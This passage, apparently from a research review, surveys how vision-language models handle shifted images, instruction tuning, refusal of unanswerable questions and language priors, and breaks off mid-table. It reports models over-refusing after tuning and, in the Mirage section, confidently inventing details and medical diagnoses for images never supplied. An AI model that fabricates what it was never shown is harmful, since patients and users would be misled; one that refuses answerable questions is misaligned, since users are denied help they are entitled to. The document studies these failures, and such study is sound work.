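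Two pairs of models in the table have nearly the same accuracy on the original images, so comparing their scores on the altered images gives a rough view of effective robustness. Molmo2-8B is twice the size of Molmo2-4B and scored 0.2 points higher on the altered images. InternVL3.5-14B scored 1.1 points higher than InternVL3.5-4B on the altered images and 0.3 points higher on the originals. Any extra robustness from size is therefore small in these models and could easily be noise.

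The range of sizes is also narrow. Qwen3-VL-30B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, fewer than the 4-billion model. Most of the parameters added in a larger model go to the language model, where they may help little if the vision encoder has already lost detail from the image.

Differences between model families were easier to see. One kind of heavy noise lowered Gemma-3-12B's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' scores by about 5, while strong pixelation lowered the InternVL models' scores by 13 points and the Qwen models' by 6. Saxena and colleagues attribute such differences to architecture, but the families also differ in their training images and tuning.

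## Does instruction tuning help or harm performance on shifted images?

Comparisons between model families cannot isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Several teams have run cleaner experiments, mostly with small open models, by testing the same model before and after tuning or by comparing copies of it tuned in different ways.

### Which weights change, and what the loss rewards

In LLaVA, visual instruction tuning changes the connector and the language model but leaves the vision encoder as it was, as Oh, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning*. A blurred photograph therefore produces the same encoder vectors before and after tuning, and only the model's use of them can change. (Some developers train the encoder too, so this does not hold for every model.)

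Instruction tuning could improve performance on shifted images by teaching the model to do the task in the prompt, such as choosing one name from a list, and by linking visual features to what the language model already knows from text. It could also harm performance, because a model trained on a narrow set of examples may lose abilities those examples do not require (catastrophic forgetting) or learn shortcuts.

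The training loss allows such shortcuts. It is −log P(y | v, x) for image vectors v, a question x and a desired answer y, so only the answer's tokens count. If the question's wording makes the answer likely, the model can reach a low loss while ignoring the image. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tried to prevent this by adding the question's tokens to the loss, so that the model must also predict the question from the image. It left stock phrases out of the loss because they are unrelated to the image.

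The model's use of images was measured as the difference between the log-probability of the correct answer given the real image and given random noise. This difference was 9 per cent larger with the new loss. Across five small models, average scores on general question answering rose by only 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, but captioning improved by up to 17.6 per cent. These were mostly standard tests, so the results show better use of ordinary images but don't show robustness to shifted ones.

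### Tuned models against their own encoders

The early evidence that instruction tuning harms performance comes from Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They tested open models of that year on four classification tasks: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and miniImagenet (100 ImageNet classes). The prompt listed every class and asked the model to choose one, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the reply matched the label. For comparison, the researchers ran each model's vision encoder as a zero-shot contrastive classifier.

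| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImagenet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | 77.4 | 95.4 | 76.0 | 78.9 |
| LLaVA-7B (same encoder) | 57.0 | 56.7 | 34.5 | 14.1 |
| LLaVA-13B (same encoder) | 53.8 | 67.7 | 44.8 | 30.1 |
| Otter (same encoder) | 49.6 | 78.1 | 57.6 | 14.9 |
| OpenCLIP g/14 | 63.7 | 89.7 | 78.9 | 83.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B (same encoder) | 45.1 | 95.0 | 17.0 | 12.8 |

The only model to beat its encoder was InstructBLIP, on CIFAR-10. On miniImagenet, every model in the table was at least 48 points behind its encoder. Oh et al. cite a second team that found in 2024 that such models were poor at simple image classification.

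"Forgetting" may not be the right word for this gap. The contrastive classifier pairs the encoder with a text encoder that the tuned models do not use, so the study is not comparing the same model before and after tuning. LENS, the study's weakest system, scored 7.1 per cent on miniImagenet with an encoder that scores 85.8 per cent. But LENS connects vision tools to an unchanged language model and has had no visual instruction tuning that could have caused forgetting.

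The format of the replies explains another part of the gap. InstructBLIP answered "a picture of a fish in a tank" when shown an aquarium fish. Zhai and colleagues also scored LLaVA's replies by using CLIP's text encoder to match each one to the nearest class name. This doubled LLaVA-7B's score on miniImagenet to 28.4 per cent, still 50 points below its vision encoder's score.

### Training the same model further

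Zhai and colleagues also compared LLaVA before and after further training on one classification dataset at a time, testing it on all four. In one version they trained only the connector, a single linear layer in this early LLaVA. In the other they also trained the language model using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The table shows results for LLaVA-7B after one pass through the training data, under both scoring methods.

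| Further training | CIFAR-10, GPT-3.5 as judge | CIFAR-10, nearest class name | miniImagenet, GPT-3.5 as judge | miniImagenet, nearest class name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 68.1 | 14.1 | 28.4 |
| Digits, connector only | 9.2 | 80.6 | 5.9 | 49.9 |
| Digits, connector and language model | 11.4 | 39.8 | 0.3 | 16.2 |
| CIFAR-100, connector only | 64.5 | 71.1 | 33.9 | 28.9 |
| CIFAR-100, connector and language model | 3.3 | 43.2 | 13.2 | 18.1 |

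After its connector was trained on digits, LLaVA lost nearly all its accuracy on CIFAR-10 when GPT-3.5 judged the replies, but gained more than 12 points when each reply was matched to the nearest class name. One published reply from a digit-trained model, "The airplane is 8," shows how this can happen. The model had recognised the aeroplane but could no longer answer the question properly, so GPT-3.5 reasonably marked such replies wrong.

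The study's evidence that tuning helps also depends on the scoring method. Training the connector on CIFAR-100 appeared to improve accuracy on miniImagenet, which Zhai and colleagues took as a sign that early tuning aligns visual and textual features. But the gain is only half a point when answers are scored by nearest class name. When training also changed the language model, accuracy on other datasets fell under almost every combination of training set and scoring method, so answer format alone does not explain those losses.

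Even then, the model retained much of its visual information. After three epochs of LoRA tuning on CIFAR-10, it labelled 98 per cent of Tibetan mastiffs "dog" and 75 per cent of aircraft carriers "ship". It still distinguished the animals from the vessels, but its answers had narrowed to the ten class names in the tuning data.

Training on classification examples restored performance on the classes they covered. After three passes that trained only the connector, LLaVA-7B scored 92.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, 83.9 on CIFAR-100 and 77.7 on miniImagenet, close to or above its encoder's scores. These results seem to come from a sample of the training images, so they are weak evidence of performance on new photographs. But a single linear layer is unlikely to memorise tens of thousands of labels, so the encoder had probably already captured the classes. The linear probes on medical images support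 the same conclusion, though less reliably.

None of the four datasets is a shifted version of another, so the experiment measures transfer to new tasks and labels, not a robustness gap. It is also an extreme case, because ordinary instruction tuning mixes many kinds of question. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a diverse mixture matters.

### A theoretical limit on the loss

Oh and colleagues instead use the instruction-tuning data as the reference distribution and analyze theoretically how much worse a tuned model can perform on data from other distributions.

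It starts from mutual information, which measures how much knowing a query X (image and question together) reduces the uncertainty about the response Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the model gives four responses equally often and the query determines which one, the mutual information is two bits. If the model gives the same response to every query, the mutual information is zero.

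Raw mutual information is not comparable across subjects, because some subjects allow more varied answers than others. Oh and colleagues therefore subtract the amount that correct responses would have:

effective mutual information (EMI) = I(query; model's response) − I(query; correct response)

Suppose a model's responses carry 2.0 units of information about general queries and 1.0 about medical ones, so the model looks half as good at medicine. If correct responses carry 2.2 and 1.1 units, subtracting these gives the model an EMI of −0.2 on general queries and −0.1 on medical ones, and by this measure it does no worse at medicine. Like effective robustness, EMI is meant to remove a difference that the model didn't cause.

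The quantity of interest is the loss under shift, EMI on the reference data minus EMI on the shifted data. In its simpler form, the theorem states

loss in EMI ≤ Ĥ × (√JS(images) + √JS(questions)) + 8 × Δ^(1/4)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the reference and shifted distributions, which is zero when they are identical and largest when they do not overlap. The visual term is large if the pictures are unlike those in the tuning data, and the textual term is large if the questions are unlike those in the tuning data, for instance because they are in another language. Ĥ is the maximum, over all queries, of the correct response's uncertainty plus the model's. Δ measures how far the model's overall mix of responses is from the correct mix, on the reference and shifted data together.

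This form assumes that the shift doesn't change which images accompany a given question, which questions accompany a given image, or the correct response to a given image and question. It can handle a change in proportions, such as more medical scans with medical questions and fewer street scenes with street questions. Blurring every picture while keeping the questions violates the assumption, because different images now accompany each question. Handling the blurred pictures requires the general form, which adds terms for changes in how images and questions pair up and in the correct response to a given image and question.

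### The test on 61 shifts

Oh and colleagues tested the simpler form on four models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. The reference was a set of open-ended questions about COCO photographs, which resemble LLaVA's tuning data. For synthetic shifts, they combined seven versions of the images (clean, or with blur or frost at three strengths each) with five versions of the text (clean, or with typing errors or replaced words at two strengths each), giving 34 shifts besides the reference. For natural shifts, they combined four image sets (COCO and three sets of more unusual pictures) with seven languages, giving 27 shifts besides the reference.

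The models' answers got worse as the shifts grew, and shifting both image and text hurt them more than shifting either alone. EMI agreed fairly well with GPT-4's judgements of answer quality, with rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.79 on the synthetic shifts and 0.46 to 0.72 on the natural ones. The estimated loss in EMI correlated with the estimated bound at 0.75 for synthetic shifts and 0.57 for natural ones, so the bound accounts for about 56 and 32 per cent of the variation in the loss.

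These correlations support the general idea that distance from the tuning data predicts worse performance. They do not test the theorem itself, which rests on a proof, and several of the synthetic shifts break its assumptions. The test on natural shifts is also partly circular, because Oh and colleagues sorted the unusual pictures into easy, normal and hard by their distance from the reference in an encoder's vectors, and the bound is also based on distances.

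The bound is of little use to someone deciding whether to trust a model on a new kind of image. It is an upper limit on the loss and may be far above the actual loss. In later measurements on LLaVA-1.5, Oh and colleagues estimated the average loss over 27 altered versions of the COCO questions at 0.026. For the last term of the bound alone to be that small, Δ would have to be about one ten-billionth. Computing Δ also requires correct responses, which a user with new images does not have. Leaving Δ out weakens the correlation, though a moderate one remains. Computing the divergences requires a sample of the tuning data, which the makers of GPT-4o and Gemini have not published.

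More fundamentally, mutual information ignores whether a response is right. A model that calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat has the same EMI as a perfect one, because its answers carry just as much information about the picture. The link between EMI and answer quality holds only if the model is already close to correct. The theory also has no term for the model before instruction tuning, and all four models tested had already been tuned, so neither the theory nor the tests can show whether tuning made them better or worse. At most, the theory suggests that a wider tuning mixture should help by bringing the reference distribution closer to later inputs.

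### Tuning that passes on less information

The theory did lead to a new method of tuning. If a model's internal vectors for a clean picture and a frosted one were more alike, the shift inside the model would be smaller. Vittle, the method in *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning*, tries to achieve this by limiting how much the vectors retain about the input. In principle it maximises

I(Z; Y) − β × I(Z; X)

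where Z stands for the internal vectors, X for the query and Y for the desired response. The first part rewards information that helps to answer, and the second penalises everything else the vectors retain about the query.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large model, so Vittle uses an approximation. After layer 24 of the language model's 32, a small network reads each token's vector and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each of its components. The model draws a random vector from that distribution, mixes it with the original, and passes the mixture to the remaining layers. Training adds a penalty to the usual loss. In the version with a fixed target, the penalty for each token is proportional to

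½ × Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

summed over the components. It is zero when every mean is 0 and every variance 1, in which case the random vector carries no information about the input. Any detail the model wants to keep has a price, and it is worth paying only if the detail improves the answers. A second version learns its own target distribution instead of using this fixed one.

Oh and colleagues tuned copies of LLaVA-1.5-7B with either the usual loss or the Vittle method, using the same data for both so that differences in the results reflect the method. They tested the models on 45 datasets covering 30 kinds of shift. Of these shifts, 27 are alterations of images, text or both, and three are collections of unusual real questions. The table gives GPT-4o's average ratings of the answers to the COCO questions.

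| Tuning method | Clean | Altered image | Altered text | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 77.8 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 62.3 |
| Usual loss with LoRA | 73.4 | 70.4 | 62.7 | 39.7 |
| Vittle, fixed target | 76.1 | 74.2 | 74.1 | 64.4 |
| Vittle, learned target | 76.7 | 73.9 | 73.0 | 62.7 |

With the fixed target, the gap between clean and altered images shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.9. Of that reduction, 0.8 points come from better answers on altered images and 1.7 from worse answers on clean ones. The fixed-target model still has higher effective robustness than the usual model, because doing worse on clean images and better on altered ones places it above any rising baseline through the usual model. Its 0.8-point advantage on altered images alone could be due to chance, but it also does better on altered text (by 1.9 points) and when both are altered (by 2.1).

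Vittle also beat usual tuning on nine corrupted versions of POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if named objects are in a picture. On the three sets of unusual real questions, the learned target raised scores from 51.6 to 54.6, from 156.9 to 168.8 and from 60.0 to 60.4. Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks barely changed. Training took about a fifth longer, but answering took about as long as before.

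Developers often use LoRA to save memory, but the LoRA row shows that, on the same data, it produced a model 4.4 points worse on clean questions and 22.6 points worse when image and text were both altered. The tuning method can thus affect robustness far more than it affects clean scores.

Oh and colleagues also tried the loss that Zhou and colleagues designed to make models attend to the image. It improved object detection on the corrupted POPE images but was not competitive on open-ended questions when the inputs were altered. Making a model use the image more apparently does not guarantee that it will be robust to changes in the image. All these results come from 2023-era architectures, including the two models the team used as further checks, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and Prism-7B.

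### Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning

Newer models usually go through reinforcement learning after supervised tuning. Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, compared the effects of the two stages on geometry problems.

The researchers built 926 problems from formal descriptions, so that a program could redraw each diagram without changing the answer. The eight variants of a diagram include flips, rotations, new letters for the points and extra lines. A model that understands the problem should give the same answer to all of them. To separate perception errors from reasoning errors, the researchers also wrote out each diagram's contents as text and asked simple questions about single facts, such as which angle measures 50 degrees.

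One study tested 13 open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, comparing versions tuned for reasoning with the models they started from. Reinforcement learning made answers more consistent across redrawn diagrams, while supervised tuning on images and text made models less robust, probably because they overfit. Reinforcement learning also improved perception of the diagrams, particularly in models that had first trained on text-only reasoning examples. Because the reinforcement learning stage was so short, this improvement fits the idea that such training mostly changes how a model uses what it learned earlier.

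That contrast doesn't establish that one method is better than the other, because the tuned models came from different teams with different data. Chung and colleagues also consider the available supervised examples with images too easy, so better examples might have done no harm. Most of the models trained with reinforcement learning had already had supervised tuning, so the comparison is often between one stage of training and two. A model that gives the same wrong answer to all eight diagrams is perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't measure accuracy.

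### Learning when to answer and when to refuse

The best response to an unfamiliar image may be to decline to answer. A model tuned to always answer will guess, and one tuned to be cautious may refuse questions it could have answered. In July 2026, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues released *MMOOC*, a benchmark for both errors. "OOC" stands for "out of context", which differs from out of distribution because the questions are unusual or fit the picture badly, while the pictures may be ordinary.

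The benchmark has more than 41,000 image-question pairs. Some questions can be answered despite a distraction, such as a false premise or an unanswerable second question. Others cannot be answered from the image, for example because the relevant object is outside the frame. Each model's score reflects both whether it correctly answered or refused and how other models rated its reasoning. The table gives simple averages of the published scores for seven of the 18 models.

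| Model | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 79 | 60 |
| o1 | 76 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 44 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 84 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58 | 14 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41 | 5 |

All seven models did much better at answering than at refusing. On these averages, the open Gemma-4-26B beats OpenAI's o1 on both kinds of question, although Zhu and colleagues write that proprietary models set the higher ceiling. The scores for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 may be inflated, because the benchmark kept a question only if all three agreed on whether it was answerable. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88 on yes-or-no questions with a misleading premise and 22 on open-ended ones. A gap that large looks more like a problem with the form of its replies than an inability to recognize that the premise is misleading.

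The before-and-after comparison is more informative. Zhu and colleagues tuned three small models in two ways, by supervised tuning and by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The table shows the score changes in points, including those on MMStar, a general multiple-choice test.

| Model | Tuning | Accuracy, answerable questions | Quality of reasons for refusing | MMStar |
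|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Supervised | +14.0 | +12.5 | −5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | DPO | +3.5 | +6.0 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Supervised | +2.0 | +6.5 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | DPO | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.7 |
| InternVL3-2B | Supervised | −2.0 | +13.5 | −4.3 |
| InternVL3-2B | DPO | −0.5 | +3.5 | −2.1 |

After tuning, every model gave better reasons for refusing but lost accuracy on MMStar. Supervised tuning produced both the larger gains and the larger losses. Zhai and colleagues saw a more severe form of this in 2023, in models two generations older.

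Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, examined what such tuning teaches, using 900 questions from *MoHoBench* (2026), an earlier benchmark of unanswerable questions that most of 28 models failed to refuse. Before tuning, InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 14, 27 and 35 per cent of the 900 questions. After supervised tuning on 10,000 examples, they refused 88, 90 and 95 per cent. DPO raised refusals to 89 per cent in the Qwen model but only to 31 per cent in InternVL3-8B.

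Many of the new refusals after supervised tuning also included an attempted answer, and these mixed replies made up as much as 31 per cent of the total. Adding an instruction to refuse when the image offers too little evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 points without any training. Moving that instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points in the InternVL models and raised them by 15 in Qwen's. A model that had simply learned to recognise missing evidence should not depend so much on where the instruction appears. Tuning probably changed how readily the model declined at least as much as it improved the model's judgement of images.

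Suresh and colleagues found no clear harm elsewhere. No tuned model refused any of 176 requests to describe a picture, and accuracy on MMMU, a college-level test, changed by between −2.2 and +0.9 points, within the range of chance. This doesn't necessarily contradict the MMStar losses, because the two teams used different tests and 650 MMMU questions are too few to rule out a drop of a point or two. Describing a picture is also about the easiest request a model can get, so these requests would detect only the most obvious over-refusal.

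## How much do language priors contribute to right and wrong answers?

If a picture doesn't contain the answer to a question, a model that answers anyway must be relying on something else, most obviously the wording of the question. It can also rely on the wording when the picture does contain the answer. A correct answer may therefore be based on the picture, on knowledge of what is usually true, or on both, and an ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

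### A dog with five legs

Bayes' rule splits the probability of an answer y, given an image v and a question x, into two parts:

P(y | v, x) ∝ P(y | x) × P(v | y, x)

P(y | x) is the language prior, and P(v | y, x) is the visual evidence, or how probable the image would be if y were the right answer. A model doesn't have to compute the two separately, but the formula shows how to combine them consistently.

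Suppose a model is given an edited photograph of a dog with five legs and the question "How many legs does this dog have?" If the text alone makes four legs 99 times as likely as five, and the image favours five by 20 to 1, the combined odds are 99 to 20 in favour of four, or a probability of about 83 per cent. A model that outputs its most probable answer will output "four" unless the image evidence for five exceeds 99 to 1.

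On ordinary photographs, the same prior helps. If a chair hides one of a normal dog's legs, the image might favour three legs over four by 5 to 1. With a prior of 99 to 1 for four over three, the model still gives four legs, the correct answer, a probability of 95 per cent.

The prior can have an extreme effect on test scores. Suppose the evidence in each picture favours one answer by 20 to 1, but that answer is wrong in one picture out of 21. A model that used only the evidence would be right about 95 per cent of the time on both normal and five-legged dogs. With the prior added, it would always answer "four" and score 100 per cent on the normal dogs and zero on the others. If one dog in a hundred had five legs, always answering "four" would be the better policy, with 99 per cent accuracy overall. So a large robustness gap on altered images is partly due to a higher score on the reference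 test, and it doesn't by itself show that a model has poor vision.

### From balanced pairs to altered logos

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) traces concern about language priors to 2017, when Goyal and others showed that models trained on VQA, an early set of questions about photographs, could often answer from the question alone. Its successor, VQA v2, matched questions with pairs of similar images that had different answers, so a guess based only on the question could be right for at most one image in the pair. In 2018 Agrawal and others released VQA-CP, in which answer frequencies differed between training and test. A model that had learned to answer "yellow" to any question about a banana's colour would then be tested on examples where other colours were more common.

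Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested much stronger models on images of familiar things with one detail changed. They gave 91 animals an extra leg, altered car and shoe logos, added or removed stars and stripes on flags, and changed the number of rows or columns on game boards. They also removed or replaced single chess pieces, changed six optical illusions so that the right answers were reversed, and drew grids with one cell that broke the pattern. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

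Five models from early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. The table shows their accuracy on the altered pictures, along with that of three other models.

| Subject | Average of the five | GPT-5 | Molmo-7B | Moondream-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1 | 4.8 | 45.8 | 74.4 |
| Logos | 6.1 | 15.0 | 19.6 | 16.9 |
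| Flags | 9.3 | 25.8 | 59.6 | 55.0 |
| Chess pieces | 26.3 | 84.7 | 24.3 | 35.1 |
| Game boards | 2.3 | 18.2 | 60.7 | 1.8 |
| Optical illusions | 50.9 | 48.5 | 54.3 | 49.8 |
| Patterned grids | 22.4 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Average | 17.1 | 30.7 | 38.4 | 33.3 |

The illusions raise the average because their questions are yes-or-no and the score includes the original versions. Without the illusions, the five models averaged about 11 per cent. Across all subjects, 76 per cent of the models' answers were the familiar ones that the alteration had made wrong.

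The perfect score on unaltered pictures is limited evidence that a model can count, because it can recall that a Go board has 19 lines each way without counting them. Some of the tasks are also hard for people, who scored between about 45 and 96 per cent under a time limit.

Removing the background helps separate the influence of the prior from poor counting. Vo and colleagues cut out the relevant object, or redrew it in a plain setting, leaving fewer cues to the familiar subject. Familiar answers fell from 76 to 35 per cent, while accuracy rose from 17 to 38 per cent and other wrong answers rose from about 7 to 27 per cent. Roughly half of the answers that stopped following the prior were still wrong, so the models also had trouble counting.

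### Models from 2026

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on a new set of 554 image pairs. In each pair, one image shows a familiar subject with the usual number of some part and the other shows an unusual number, such as a rabbit with two ears and a rabbit with four. Most of the numbers are small, so wrong answers are less likely to be simple counting errors. The models chose among four options, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

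The models' average accuracy was 91.6 per cent on the ordinary images and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. The majority answer of 25 people, who saw each image for a few seconds, was right for 98.9 per cent of the ordinary images and 97.5 per cent of the altered ones. A majority vote removes individual slips, so one person would score somewhat lower. When the models were wrong about an altered image, they gave the usual number 77 per cent of the time.

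Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the ordinary images, 96.9 per cent, but scored 47.5 per cent on the altered ones. The open model Gemma-4-31B had the highest accuracy on the altered images, 64.6 per cent. On this task, a higher score on ordinary images doesn't guarantee a higher score on altered ones, because models can answer correctly on ordinary images from recall alone.

These models did much better than those of early 2025, but the two sets of images and the answer formats differ, so the scores do not measure progress. They also do not show what the leading models can do at their best. Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off in the main test, and the only proprietary models they included were Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. When they switched reasoning on for four open models, accuracy on the altered images rose by 3.8 points.

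The evidence on model size is mixed. Vo and colleagues found that the larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models gave the familiar answer more often than the smaller, by 15 points, as did the larger of two Pixtral models, by 13. They suggest that models with more knowledge have stronger priors. But in all the newer families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested except Gemma 3, larger models gave the usual number less often and were more accurate.

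Reminding a model of the usual fact can make it harder for the model to answer correctly when an image contradicts that fact. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, included such a reminder in the prompt before asking about the altered image. GPT-5 scored 78.3 per cent on original images and 46.7 per cent on altered ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7 and 46.6 per cent. The reminders make this a stress test, so the scores don't estimate how often such errors occur in use.

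### Does the visual evidence reach the answer?

Vo and colleagues tested whether a model answers "four" because its vision encoder misses the fifth leg, in which case the prior only makes up for missing visual information, or whether the encoder registers the leg and the error arises later. They trained linear probes at three points inside one model, a small LLaVA-OneVision with a language model of 0.5 billion parameters. The medical experiments lacked this layer-by-layer test.

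| Where the answer came from | Animals, four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 95.3 | 99.4 |
| Probe after the connector | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| Probe on the last language-model layer | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| The model's own answer | 49.7 | 65.5 |

Chance is 50 per cent throughout. The model answered "four" for 99.4 per cent of the five-legged animals, although a simple classifier could identify them using the model's last layer. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the change but the language model overrides this information with knowledge from its training.

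The rectangle results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Pictures have no usual number of rectangles, yet the model was wrong about a third of the time, while the probe was never wrong. The model evidently had trouble using visual information even without a strong prior to overcome. The animal probes may also have had an unfair advantage, because an image generator had added the fifth leg to an existing picture, and a probe can learn to detect traces of editing.

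An experiment with o4-mini also suggests that the errors have more than one cause. Without help, the model gave the usual number of legs for 97 per cent of the altered animals. Vo and colleagues then showed it labelled examples, including a five-legged animal, and hinted that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs. With this help, it gave the usual number only 13 per cent of the time but was right only 8 per cent of the time, so most of its answers were wrong in some other way. GPT-4.1 was right 61 per cent of the time with the same help, though for a mammal the example and the hint together make "five" easy to guess.

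Alzahrani and colleagues tried to make 14 open models use more of the visual evidence by increasing their attention to the relevant parts of each image. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points on average, even though the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model after seeing the results. Warning the models that some images were digitally altered added 4.3 points, as did blurring everything except the relevant parts. These gains are consistent with the models underusing visual evidence, but each is small compared with the 42-point accuracy gap between ordinary and altered images.

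Training models to point at objects may help more. Moondream-2B and the Molmo models learned to give the coordinates of objects, and Vo and colleagues used a counting function in Moondream that returns only a list of points. This leaves little room for the model to answer "four legs" from memory. Moondream, which has only about two billion parameters, counted the legs correctly for 74 per cent of the altered animals. Molmo-72B reached 90 per cent on the animals when it used pointing, compared with 49 per cent overall. But Moondream got none of the patterned grids right and under 2 per cent of the game boards, so pointing works only if the model can find the things it has to count.

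### Language priors and visual spurious cues

The question about the altered animals, "How many legs does this animal have?", did not name them, so its wording alone gives little reason to prefer four over two, six or eight. Alzahrani and colleagues tested the effect of naming the subject by replacing names in their questions with general words, such as "animal" for "parrot". Accuracy and the share of usual answers barely changed. The models apparently recognise the subject in the image and then recall the usual number.

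To fit this case, the formula needs the image split into the recognisable subject, s, and the detail in question, d:

P(y | s, d, x) ∝ P(y | s, x) × P(d | y, s, x)

P(y | s, x) is the expectation once the model has recognised a dog. It is not strictly a language prior, because it depends on the image, although much of the knowledge behind it may come from text. The model can also learn that dogs have four legs from training photographs, since almost all the dogs in them do, and neither experiment separates the two sources. Words do have some effect, since accuracy fell by 4.5 points when Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name above the picture.

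A visual spurious cue, such as a beach that leads a model to report a surfboard that is not there, is different from a language prior. Removing the image removes the beach's influence but leaves the language prior intact. To detect a visual cue, researchers have to compare images with and without it, as CounterAnimal tried to do with animal backgrounds.

*Seeing What's Not There* (Hosseini et al., 2025) introduces SpurLens, which automates this search to test large multimodal models. GPT-4 proposes objects that might act as cues, and an object detector finds images with and without them. The models recognised objects less accurately when the usual cues were missing. Cues also made them report absent objects far more often, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Testing the models without images would have missed both problems, because they depend on what is in the picture.

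### What remains when the image is gone

A model's accuracy without the image measures how well it can answer from the question and answer options alone, but the figure means little unless it is compared with chance. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, took 960 questions from ten existing tests and kept the correct answer and one wrong answer for each, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The 20 models they tested scored between 57 and 94 per cent with the images and between 49 and 60 per cent without them.

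| Model | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.5 | 55.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 88.4 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.3 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.0 | 59.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.9 | 51.4 |
| CLIP B/32 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

(CLIP cannot run without an image, so it received a plain grey one.)

Without the image, the models scored 49 to 60 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If a model can answer a share k of the questions from the text and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus one. For GPT-4.1, k is about 19 per cent, the highest of the 20 models. It is about 10 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 3 per cent for LLaVA, which is within the range of chance for 960 questions. The better models therefore needed the image for most of what they achieved on these questions.

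The result depends on the choice of tests. SugarCrepe, one of the ten, was built because models could pass earlier tests of the same kind by exploiting flaws in the wrong answer options, so a less carefully assembled set of questions could give a very different result.

Singla and colleagues varied the questions instead. They took 540 images and their questions from 21 existing tests and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each image. Three drew on the original question to some extent. For the fourth, Gemini saw only the image. They reasoned that a question with no link to an existing one would give away less of its answer.

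Without images, six open models with 4 to 11 billion parameters scored about 1 to 9 per cent. A language model judged the replies, so there is no fixed chance level, and a model that declined to guess would presumably be marked wrong. With images, accuracy was much lower on questions written from the image alone than on the original questions.

| Model | Original question | Question written from the image alone |
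|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.8 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1 | 33.3 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8 | 10.0 |

The loss of textual clues is unlikely to explain this fall. When the images were withheld, the six open models scored only 5 to 9 per cent on the *original* questions. This suggests they could rarely answer from the text alone, so removing the clues could hardly have lowered their scores by the 25 to 40 points they lost.

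The new questions are probably just harder. Claude rated the difficulty of the original questions at 2.5 on a five-point scale and the new ones, which were written from the image alone, at 4.1. Human reviewers also corrected 43 per cent of the answers that Gemini had supplied for the new questions. The experiment is good evidence that these questions need the image, but only weakly supports the claim that rephrasing exposed a reliance on text.

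### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Many models describe an image they were never given instead of saying that it is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about pictures, such as which type of fracture an X-ray showed, without attaching the pictures. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers added the kinds of instruction often used in tests, the rate rose to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models.

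The invented details were often alarming. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose nonexistent medical images of several kinds, 200 times for each kind. Taken together, diagnoses of disease were more common than normal findings or replies that gave no diagnosis, and they included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, such a model may report cancer instead of saying that the image is missing.

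Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six standard tests, with and without the images or video. They report that without them, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. This simple ratio counts lucky guesses as retained ability, but their results for individual tests make it possible to correct for this by comparing only the accuracy above chance.

| Test and chance level | Model | With images | Without | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
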